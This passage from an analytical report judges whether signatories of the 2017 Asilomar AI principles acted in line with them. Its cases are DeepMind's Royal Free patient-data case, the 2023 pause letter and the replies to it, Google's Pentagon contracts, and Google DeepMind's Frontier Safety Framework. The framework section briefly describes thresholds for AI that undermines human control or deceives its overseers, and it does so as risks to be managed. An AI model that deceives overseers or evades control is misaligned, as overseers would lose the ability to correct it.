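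On 3 July 2017, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, ruled that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) announcement, the trust had not adequately informed patients, who would not reasonably have expected anyone to use their information in this way. The ICO imposed no fine. Its requests to the trust included establishing a proper legal basis for the project, assessing the project's effect on privacy and commissioning an audit.

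**Wording.** Principle 12 gives people a right to access, manage and control the data they generate, and the Future of Life Institute's text gives "AI systems' power to analyze and utilize that data" as the reason. DeepMind could therefore object that Streams did not use AI. The campaign group medConfidential (2017) disputed this and pointed to a research project. The Court of Appeal confirms that in November 2015 an NHS ethics committee approved a DeepMind project on "using machine learning" to predict kidney injury, but it also records the companies' evidence that DeepMind did not pursue the project.

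Principle 12 bases the right on the power of AI, and an AI company with 1.6 million medical records has that power whether or not it has used it yet, so the dispute doesn't have to be settled here.

The "Personal Privacy" principle covers the records even though, read literally, it might seem not to, because hospital staff and not the patients generated them. That reading would exclude blood tests and diagnoses, which can't be the ordinary meaning of a principle with that name. The principle requires at least that people know who has their data, since nobody can manage records without knowing where they are. The ICO's findings came close to this. Mishcon de Reya, the law firm that later acted for the patients, reported in *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) that the legal principles breached included the one on processing data in line with people's rights.

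**Timing.** The bulk transfer took place fifteen months before the Asilomar conference, so this report does not judge it against the principles. It does judge the live feed after January 2017 and DeepMind's response to the ruling. This later period was less objectionable than what came before. The ICO had investigated the testing of Streams in late 2015 and 2016, but from February 2017 clinicians were using the app to treat patients. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO let Streams keep using the data after the ruling while the trust fixed the problems.

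All this assumes that Suleyman signed around the time of the conference, not shortly before August 2018, the date of the surviving copy of the displayed list.

**Authority.** Suleyman led DeepMind's health work and knew about the concerns before the conference. In November 2016, the trust's medical director copied him into a letter enclosing new agreements to replace the 2015 one (Powis, 2016). In December, the National Data Guardian, who advises the health service on patient confidentiality, copied him into another letter. She wrote that it was "absolutely paramount" to use patient data transparently and securely (Caldicott, 2016).

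The ICO ruled against the trust alone because, in law, the trust was the data controller, which decides how to use the data, and DeepMind was a processor acting on its instructions. DeepMind's role as a processor reduces its responsibility under principle 12 but doesn't remove it, because the principle doesn't specify who must honour the right and the companies had accepted a contract with unusually wide terms. Hassabis, as chief executive, could presumably have stopped the project, so he shares some of the responsibility. Legg, the chief scientist, had no known part in it.

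Most of the evidence is first-hand, and some of it comes from Suleyman himself. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) pointed out that the findings were about the trust, but admitted that DeepMind had treated Streams as a tool for clinicians rather than as something accountable to patients and the public. "We got that wrong," they wrote. DeepMind Health (2017) repeated to its independent reviewers that it should have engaged with patients much earlier.

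The judges did not decide how many patients' data DeepMind used in testing. Google's witness said 200 to 300, while the claimant's lawyer cited a letter from the ICO to argue that it was all 1.6 million. The number makes little difference under principle 12, because patients lost control of their records when the trust transferred them.

Two other documents are less favourable to DeepMind than they look. The Court of Appeal rejected the patients' claim because that form of lawsuit required all 1.6 million of them to have a realistic case, and it expressly did not decide whether individual patients had valid claims. A law firm's audit, commissioned by the trust, concluded in 2018 that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence. But the National Data Guardian did not accept that testing the app was part of direct care, and the ICO's *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019*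 (2019) found the audit's approach to confidentiality inconsistent with accepted thinking. The ICO was nevertheless satisfied by then that the trust had completed the actions the ICO had required.

Suleyman's conduct after signing was partly in line with principle 12. He publicly admitted the failure within the year, and DeepMind published its contracts, consulted patients and invited outside reviewers to examine its work. But the improvements Suleyman and King listed were about openness and oversight, and none let patients manage or withdraw their own records. If the same transfer had happened in October 2017, the verdict would have been "contrary".

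Streams is also relevant to principle 14, on benefiting as many people as possible, and considering only principle 12 would leave out the favorable half of the story. Suleyman and King reported that nurses said the app saved them up to two hours a day. This is the developers' account of their own product a few months after its launch, so on this evidence alone the verdict under principle 14 is "impossible to judge".

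## The 2023 pause letter and how the signatories answered it

Six years after the Asilomar conference, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) quoted principle 20 in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) to support its demand that AI laboratories stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4, and was public by 29 March. FLI was telling AI developers that they fell short of a standard many of their leaders had endorsed, and several of those leaders replied in public.

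### The argument of the letter

FLI's reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI systems that can compete with human intelligence pose profound risks. FLI cites research, and also an interview in which Altman admitted to being "a little bit scared" and one in which Hassabis urged caution.
2. Principle 20 says that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources".
3. This level of planning "is not happening". Laboratories are instead racing to build systems that even their creators can't understand, predict or reliably control.
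4. Developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Unelected technology leaders should not make that decision for everyone.
5. OpenAI itself had written that "at some point" it may be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast their use of computing power grows. FLI answered: "That point is now."
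6. All laboratories should therefore pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the laboratories can't arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the laboratories and independent experts to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI*, published on 31 March 2023, stressed that other AI research could continue and that the demand applied to a very small group of developers.

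Principle 20 alone doesn't establish the need for a pause. It calls for care in proportion to what is at stake but doesn't mention pausing. Someone who accepts it can still deny that the planning is inadequate or that a pause would improve it. FLI did little to answer either objection. The letter has footnotes on the risks of AI, the abilities of GPT-4 and technologies that society has halted before, such as human cloning, but none on the claim that adequate planning "is not happening". That claim would also have been hard to prove, because the principle doesn't specify how much care is enough.

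FLI added its own standard, which nobody had accepted by signing principle 20: the new protocols should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The footnote cites the OECD's AI principles as a precedent, but their standard is much lower, that systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". Regulators approve many medicines with known and reasonable risks, whereas courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt to convict someone of a crime.

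The February 2023 quotation from OpenAI only partly supports the demand. OpenAI had said only that a limit on the growth of computing power "may" become important, and a ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 is roughly the strictest such limit, since it sets the growth at zero. Still, it is fair to ask a company that says a certain point will come how anyone would recognise it.

Principle 5 would have been a better basis for the letter's call for shared protocols, which is close to the principle's idea of cooperation on safety standards, but FLI did not cite it. Principle 5 would not have justified the pause. However, refusing even to discuss common protocols would have been harder for a laboratory to reconcile with principle 5 than with principle 20.

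### Whether the appeal was fair

There is a good case that FLI's request was fair. The leaders had signed the principles voluntarily and could expect somebody to ask whether they were living up to them, and FLI accused no individual of breaking a promise. A laboratory could also survive the delay. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told WIRED, in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* (2023), that the company had spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety and alignment after training it. FLI was also offering the laboratories some help, because it believed that they wanted a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

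The opposing argument is that the principles had to be general to win wide support in 2017, and FLI cited that support, calling them "widely-endorsed", in a letter that made a far more specific demand. FLI had polled a group that included the laboratories' leaders in 2017, whereas its staff wrote the 2023 letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories heard of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign.

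The demand was also vague about which systems it covered. "More powerful than GPT-4" had no agreed meaning, and FLI suggested a measure, the total computation in a training run, only in the FAQs. WIRED pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone could verify a halt. As a precedent, FLI chose the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA rather than its own 2017 conference. But the scientists of the 1970s had halted their own experiments before meeting to agree on rules, while FLI was asking other people to halt theirs.

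It was fair to challenge the signatories by appealing to principle 20, but it would have been unfair to accuse those who refused to pause of breaking it, because the principle doesn't cover pausing. Still, anyone who had endorsed "commensurate care" and was running a leading laboratory owed the public some explanation of why the existing care was enough, and few of the replies contain one.

### The people who signed

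Musk, Bengio and Russell signed the pause letter. So did Tom Gruber and Grady Booch, who are on the displayed list of Asilomar signatories, and Bart Selman and Roman Yampolskiy, who had explained their views of the principles to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2017. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and FLI's *FLI Open Letters* page later listed 31,810.

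DeepMind researchers Victoria Krakovna (also a co-founder of FLI), Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar are among the prominent signatories. IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI* reported a few signatories from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft but none from OpenAI.

None of the seven Asilomar signatories who signed the pause letter could have trained a successor to GPT-4 in the next six months. Bengio and Russell, who had helped with the text, were academics. The pause would have restricted other people, so the seven gave up little by signing, and their signatures are better evidence of what they believed than of what they would have given up.

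The timing matters most for Musk, because he was about to become a competitor. He had registered X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, almost two weeks before the date on the letter. In April he told Fox News that he would build a ChatGPT rival called "TruthGPT", and on 12 July he launched xAI publicly. An obvious suspicion is that he wanted the leading companies to pause while he caught up. FLI replied to such worries that six months is too short for anyone to catch up. The pause would also have applied to xAI, but a company with no model loses nothing by promising not to train one better than GPT-4.

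Musk's own comments undermine his signature more than the timing does. At a technology conference in France in June, he said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted to say for the record that he favoured one (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). Starting an AI company violated neither the 23 principles nor the letter, but it added another competitor to a race that he had just called dangerous.

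The early list of signatures was unreliable. According to FLI, someone broke the embargo by sharing the letter on social media, and pranksters added other people's names. Commenters under *FLI open letter*, an online forum post, noticed that LeCun's name was false. FLI said by 31 March that it had improved its checks and that the names at the top were genuine. LeCun had disowned the signature almost at once, which supports the assumption that an equally well-known leader would also have noticed a false signature on the Asilomar principles.

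### Altman's reply

According to TechStory, Altman tweeted on 30 March that a good future with artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at almost any task) would need three things: the technical ability to align a superintelligence, "sufficient coordination among most of the leading AGI efforts" and an effective global regulatory framework. Altman didn't mention the letter in the tweet, but FLI had asked for much the same things.

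Altman answered the letter directly on 13 April, speaking by video to an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) quotes him as saying that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He also objected that an earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet* reports that he added that the letter was "sort of silly" in this sense.

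Altman's complaint about GPT-5 was accurate but out of date. WIRED had quoted the mistaken phrase from a draft, and on 29 March, two weeks before Altman spoke, it updated its article to match the corrected letter.

Altman's better objection was that the letter left out other things OpenAI was doing on top of GPT-4, which raised "all sorts of safety issues." In March the company had announced plugins, which let GPT-4 look up outside information and take actions for its users. A limit on training new models would not have covered plugins. FLI's threshold was crude, but Altman's own company was creating the risks he described.

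Altman agreed with part of the letter. He told the MIT audience that "the safety bar has got to increase" as capabilities become more serious, which is close to a paraphrase of principle 20, but he said the letter was not "the optimal way to address it". As evidence that OpenAI was already taking enough care, he cited the six months it had waited before releasing GPT-4. (Gizmodo reported this as six months of training, but SiliconANGLE reported that the wait came after training, which matches what Wong told WIRED.) That was a real delay, and no other reply came as close to describing a laboratory's planning. In the reported remarks, Altman did not explain how OpenAI would know when the "some point" in its own statement had arrived.

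By Altman's account, OpenAI then did some of what the letter had asked for. He told a US Senate hearing on 16 May that the company had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, and in June he said "We are nowhere close to it", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). Musto's *OpenAI CEO says era of giant AI models is over* (2023) reports that he had also told the MIT audience that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways.

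This was not a pause in FLI's sense, because OpenAI promised nothing and no outsider could check. The Decoder noted that Morgan Stanley had claimed in February, based on Nvidia's chip sales, that GPT-5 was already in training. The main reason Altman gave in June was that OpenAI was still looking for the new ideas it needed, though he also mentioned safety audits. If he was telling the truth, a formal commitment would have required little change to OpenAI's plans. He could have offered to make his schedule a promise on condition that Google made the same one. The purpose of the promise would have been to bind OpenAI even if its plans changed.

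### Google's answer, Hassabis and Kurzweil

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who is not known to have signed the principles, responded to the letter in a podcast interview published on 31 March. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* that, when asked why he couldn't simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, Pichai said this would mean little if others carried on, and that there was "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". He thought the spirit of the letter was good and that its organisers had meant it to start a conversation.

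FLI had anticipated this answer, since it had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause. Pichai agreed that AI needed regulation but did not ask governments for a moratorium. The problem of coordination therefore explains why Google would not stop alone, but not why it didn't support a government-imposed pause.

Hassabis refused to sign, and the only record of his reasons is retrospective. The forum post *williamkiely's Shortform* quotes Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine*, in which Hassabis says, "I didn't sign because a six-month moratorium doesn't help." He argued that only the signatories would have stopped, and that a useful pause would need the whole world, including China, to take part and somebody to monitor it. He also thought a pause could make things worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving. After a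 ten-year moratorium, a lone programmer at home would have the computing power of a data centre, whereas there were currently only a few leading developers, who all knew each other.

The point about monitoring is strong, since FLI had demanded verification without offering a method. The point about chips is much weaker, because Hassabis had to extend the six months to ten years to make it work. Chips do not improve enough in six months to give anyone a data centre's computing power at home. The letter also asked "all key actors" to pause, not only its signatories.

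Hassabis objected to the proposed pause but did not defend the existing level of planning. He said in the interview that the race was already "insane", which largely concedes FLI's description of it. He was speaking to a biographer years later, so the passage is better evidence of how he now justifies his refusal than of what he thought in March 2023.

Kurzweil, who worked at Google, is the clearest example of a signatory who kept the principle and rejected the pause. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) wrote that he had taken part in the 2017 conference and helped create its guidelines, and so knew "that safety is a critical issue." He didn't sign the letter because he thought "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague, those who paused could fall far behind those who did not, and delay would hold back work in medicine, education and renewable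 energy. He believed the safety concerns could be dealt with in "a more tailored way". His position is consistent with principle 20, but it depends on this alternative, which he did not describe.

### LeCun's rejection of the premise

LeCun was the only leader among the Asilomar signatories to directly dispute the letter's factual premise. "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise," he tweeted in March. He later deleted the tweet, according to IoT World Today, but he defended the same view at length in early April in an online discussion with Andrew Ng, who had attended the Asilomar conference.

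In the transcript *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, LeCun called the proposed delay "a new wave of obscurantism" and compared it to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press. He had no doubt that machines would match or surpass human intelligence in every domain within the next few decades, but thought this was too far off for useful work on safety. He said that nobody can design seatbelts for a car that doesn't exist, and that discussions of how to make such AI systems safe were "premature".

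LeCun supported regulating products but not research and development, and he then said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, done largely for Microsoft, and not research. This works against him, because it implies that the letter was aimed at the kind of activity he thought governments could regulate. He could reply that he meant rules on public release, not on training, and he does seem to have meant that. His disagreement with the letter is then narrower than the word "obscurantism" suggests.

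LeCun's position is hard to reconcile with principle 20, though not impossible. Under the principle, people should plan for advanced AI, which means starting before it exists. LeCun expected machines to surpass people within decades and still called discussion of their safety premature. But if advanced AI is decades away, the commensurate amount of care today may be small, and some people signed in 2017 on that understanding. Whether his position was contrary to the principle depends on how early planning has to begin, so the verdict is "impossible to judge".

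Ng made the best argument against the 1970s precedent FLI cited. He said containment rules made sense then because researchers were working with viruses that could plausibly have escaped and infected people, but he saw no realistic way for an AI system to escape. He suggested more safety research, transparency and auditing instead of a pause. VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call* attributed some of Ng's words to LeCun, including the remark that a pause would create a lot of harm, so the transcript is the safer source for both men.

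### Signatories whose replies are unclear

Legg, Suleyman, Sutskever, Dean and Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google in 2017, are not among the prominent names that FLI displayed under the pause letter. FLI would have been eager to show their names, so they very probably didn't sign. Neither WIRED nor Mollman's two reports on the reactions quote any of the five, who may still have commented elsewhere.

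Suleyman was then chief executive of Inflection AI. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), his co-founder Reid Hoffman accused the letter's organisers of "virtue signaling" and said that it "hurts the cause", but his comments don't establish Suleyman's view. *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI*, a post on an online forum, concluded from Suleyman's public statements that Inflection did not seem to have a plan for AI that pursues goals its makers never intended, and seemed much worse prepared than OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. This is one outsider's reading of a young company, but it is more relevant to principle 20 than Hoffman's comments.

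What Sutskever did after the letter is easier to find than what he said about it. In July 2023 he became joint head of a new OpenAI team meant to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Principle 20 calls for this sort of planning, and the work went ahead without the pause the letter had asked for.

### What the companies did from March to September 2023

In September 2023, MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* said of the pause, "Well, that didn't happen, obviously." The companies differed in how far they went against the letter's terms.

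Google went furthest, announcing on 20 April that it would merge DeepMind and Google Brain under Hassabis. Pichai said the merger would significantly accelerate the company's progress in AI. The new unit's main project was Gemini, a model that Google said in May was still in training. When Google released Gemini in December, it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. If so, Google spent the six months of the proposed pause developing the kind of model FLI had asked laboratories not to train, and Hassabis was in charge of the work. He shares that responsibility with Pichai, who had already rejected the pause for the whole company.

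Altman said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. Google was using the time to catch up. This confirms that stopping alone gives rivals an opening, but it is awkward for those who said a pause would only help competitors, because Google had used that argument to decline and was the company that benefited.

Meta released its model Llama 2 on 18 July and let most companies use and adapt it for free. Meta's researchers reported that it was still well behind GPT-4, so it fell outside the letter's terms. Inflection announced at the end of June that it had raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, and that it was building a cluster of 22,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. The letter did not prohibit raising money, but Inflection presumably wanted that many chips so that its models could soon match or surpass GPT-4.

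In July, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Inflection were among seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including a promise to test models internally and externally before release. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, told Axios that the commitments were "not nearly up to the task". A few days after the commitments, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic set up the Frontier Model Forum to work together on safety.

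Altman, Hassabis and Suleyman partly followed principle 5 in these months. Their companies agreed on a common list of promises, which was more cooperation than there had been in March. But each company judged for itself whether it had kept them, which does little to prevent cutting corners. LeCun did not run Meta, and there is too little evidence of his part in its commitments to reach the same verdict on him.

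In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), Aguirre said the companies acknowledged massive risks and the potential need for a pause but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" they might slow down. This charge is more precise than the one in the letter, and the replies support it. Altman, Pichai and Kurzweil all accepted that safety mattered, but none named a condition under which he would stop. In the same press release, Bengio and Russell had turned their attention from companies to governments. Bengio praised lawmakers' openness and urged them to act quickly.

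The failure of the pause is only weak evidence of bad faith, because its supporters had not expected it to succeed. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never thought the letter would stop the companies, which he described as locked in a "race to the bottom". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who signed, said he had wanted to publicise experts' fears and see how people responded. Musk had said much the same in June. Pichai's guess that the letter was a conversation starter proved fairly accurate.

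### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May, two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which ranks the danger from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Suleyman, Altman, Hassabis, Legg and Sutskever signed it. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that staff verified signatories through email or personal contact, and that "leaders from Meta have not signed". LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist.

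| Asilomar signatory | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Russell | Signed | Signed |
| Musk | Signed | Did not sign |
| Gruber, Booch | Signed | Not among the names displayed |
| Altman, Hassabis | Declined | Signed |
| Legg, Suleyman, Sutskever, Norvig, Goodfellow | Not among the names displayed | Signed |
| Kurzweil | Declined | Not among the names displayed |
| Dean | Not among the names displayed | Not among the names displayed |
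| LeCun | Declined | Did not sign |

Two xAI co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, are also on the list. The Center for AI Safety gives xAI as their employer, although the company did not launch until July, so they either signed late or had their job titles updated.

The one-sentence statement required nothing of its signatories, so it drew people who had not signed the pause letter. It contains no deadline, no threshold and no claim that anybody is failing. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Fortune that longer texts can bury the main message and that "people might object to small details". In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023) gave a more cynical explanation, that the lack of detail appealed to AI leaders because the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next.

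Both explanations are probably right, but neither accounts for people who thought that AI was dangerous and that the pause was a bad idea. One was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology who had left Google that spring to warn about it and no longer had a lab to protect. He opposed the pause, arguing that the research would happen in China instead, but he signed the extinction statement.

Hassabis told Mallaby that he had "thought long and hard" before signing and would have liked another sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to contradict the idea, which he attributed to LeCun, that there was no risk at all. He said the danger was "nonzero," though "we have no idea of the timescale."

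Altman, Hassabis, Legg, Sutskever and Suleyman signed the May 2023 statement, which ranked the risk from AI with nuclear war. That made it difficult for them to use one of the easier defences under principles 20 and 21, that advanced AI was still too remote to need much attention. They could still argue that a pause was the wrong remedy, but they had set a very high standard for whatever they did instead. LeCun, who rejected both the alarm and the pause, had not set himself that standard.

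## The record of Hassabis, Legg and Dean at Google DeepMind

Hassabis, Legg and Dean have all worked for Google or its subsidiary DeepMind since before they signed the principles, so almost ten years of the company's conduct may count for or against them. How much of it counts depends on what each had the power to decide.

### What the three could decide

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. TIME reported ten years later that the founders had obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. They then spent years seeking a firmer guarantee. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they wanted a separate legal structure like those non-profit groups use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google refused, and DeepMind's leaders told staff in April 2021 that the talks were over.

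The founders deserve credit for seeing the problem early and trying to solve it. Because the attempt failed, any promise about DeepMind's technology lasted only as long as Google's parent company, Alphabet, wanted it to. Hassabis stayed anyway, and the 2023 merger with Google Brain put him in charge of Google's main AI models. He then had far more say over how Google built and tested them, but he still worked for Pichai, who speaks for the whole company. It was Pichai who signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety for Google in September 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reported.

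Legg leads DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which recommends safety measures rather than imposing them, according to Google DeepMind (2025). A separate forum called Launch Review approves the release of DeepMind's models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Dean, the chief scientist, has a great deal of influence over research but no obvious authority over contracts.

Hassabis is therefore responsible for how Google DeepMind tests and releases its models, and for its military contracts to the extent that he supported them. Legg and Dean are responsible mainly for the advice they gave and for what they said or failed to say in public.

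### Weapons and surveillance

Google's policy on weapons began with staff protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which the company had developed AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and that dozens resigned the following month. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June it published a set of AI principles.

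In its 2018 AI principles, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. But its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google would continue to work with "governments and the military in many other areas", including cybersecurity and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

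The 2018 policy was in line with principle 18 and went well beyond it, because the principle covers only lethal autonomous weapons. Most of the credit belongs to Pichai and the employees who protested. But a month later Hassabis and Legg themselves signed an FLI pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge is much better than principle 18 for judging an individual, because it specifies who must refrain from what.

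In February 2025, Google dropped the exclusions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, explained the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. Their two main reasons were that AI had evolved rapidly since 2018 and that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", which they thought democracies should win. The Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported that Google now promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work consistent with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

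The first reason justifies a revision, but not this one, because if AI has become more capable since 2018, weapons that use it have become more dangerous and the case for excluding them is at least as strong as before. The second reason is more awkward for someone who signed principle 18, since arms races happen when each side gives up restraint because the other is advancing. However, Hassabis and Manyika were writing about AI in general, and a democracy can want better logistics or cyber defence without wanting autonomous weapons.

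The verdict on the revision is "impossible to judge" because principle 18 can be read in two ways. If it only means that people shouldn't join an arms race, deleting a sentence from a policy doesn't breach it. If it means that people should help to prevent one, Google removed one of its own safeguards. There is much less doubt that the revision can be attributed to Hassabis, since he put his name to the announcement.

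Google's defence work then grew quickly. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives all defence personnel access to Google's Gemini chatbot. In March 2026, Google supplied the Pentagon's three million staff with AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, for unclassified work. On 27 April, it signed an agreement for classified work. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that Google was one of eight companies the Pentagon named on 1 May as having such agreements.

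The Pentagon may use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, which drew on reporting by The Information, the contract states that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily mean a person is involved between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Google replied that the deal extended an existing agreement and that the company still opposed both uses.

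The contract also uses the phrase "should not be used for". Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, objected in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* that "should not" places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

Under principle 18, the classified contract is also "impossible to judge", because the evidence is secret. More than 600 employees had warned of this in a letter to Pichai. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) summarises their argument that classified use would prevent Google from monitoring what the military did with its models. The 2018 pledge creates a harder problem for Hassabis and Legg, who promised in it not to support the use of autonomous weapons. Google has now given up most of its ability to find out whether it is supporting their use. The reports on the deal record no objection from either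 man.

Dean had been more outspoken. In February 2026 he wrote on social media that mass surveillance "violates the Fourth Amendment", the US constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. Over 100 employees then urged him to refuse any military deal that crossed basic lines on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Transformer noted that he said nothing about the contract when the news broke, though he posted that day about the twentieth anniversary of Google Translate. Dean probably couldn't have stopped the contract, but he could have objected to it, and a chief scientist has less to fear from objecting than almost anyone else at the company. Surveillance falls outside principle 18, so his silence didn't breach it, but he can't be credited with opposing the deal either.

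Some of his colleagues risked more. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said publicly that he was "incredibly ashamed". Another DeepMind researcher told Transformer that senior managers had repeatedly insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon and had asked staff to trust them. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left over the contracts in June. In October, the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over DeepMind's military work (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several others who had left or were preparing to, according to *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026). By late October, the 2026 protests had not ended a contract, as the 2018 protests had.

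### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind's main answer to principles 6 and 21 is its safety framework, which Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, announced in May 2024. Under the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company goes through five steps:

1. It works out how a model could lead to severe harm and sets a "critical capability level" for each route, meaning the least a model would have to be able to do. The routes are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and AI that speeds up AI research or undermines human control.
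2. Before the first release of a new model outside Google, staff run "early warning evaluations" to find out how close it is to each level. They also set an alert threshold a little below each critical level, in case a model reaches that level before the next round of tests.
3. If a model crosses an alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and prepares a response. This usually means protecting the model's weights from theft and adding safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring how people use it.
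4. Google estimates the risk that remains. For a model at a critical level, staff must also write a "safety case", which is an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.
5. An internal body decides whether to accept that risk, and the model can go out only if it does.

Some levels are much more precise than others. A model reaches the highest level for AI research when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. The critical level for cyberattacks is "sufficient uplift" to cause additional harm "at severe scale", which leaves much more to Google's judgement.

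Google DeepMind writes that mitigations should be "proportionate with expected impact", which is close to the wording of principle 21, but it adds that this means balancing safety with innovation.

One is that the safeguards in step 3 have to be adequate only for releases and for some high-risk uses inside Google. The company can keep training a model it considers too dangerous to release, as long as it thinks the weights are secure enough.

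The other rule allows Google to consider what competitors have already released. If a similar model with few safeguards is publicly available, Google may conclude that its own model would add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, because strong safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another. But if every company follows the rule, each can cite the others' low standards to justify its own, and principle 5 is supposed to prevent this corner-cutting.

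Google has revised the framework three times:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Stronger security protocols; an approach to AI that deceives its overseers |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A critical level for manipulation; safety cases for large internal uses of models that advance AI research |
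| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe; more protection against insiders and criminal groups; a section on governance |

The revisions have broadened the framework. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended safety cases to internal use because a model that helps to build its successors can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. Google also acknowledged in version 2.0 that it was still "actively researching" how to handle models capable of more advanced deception, as The Decoder reported.

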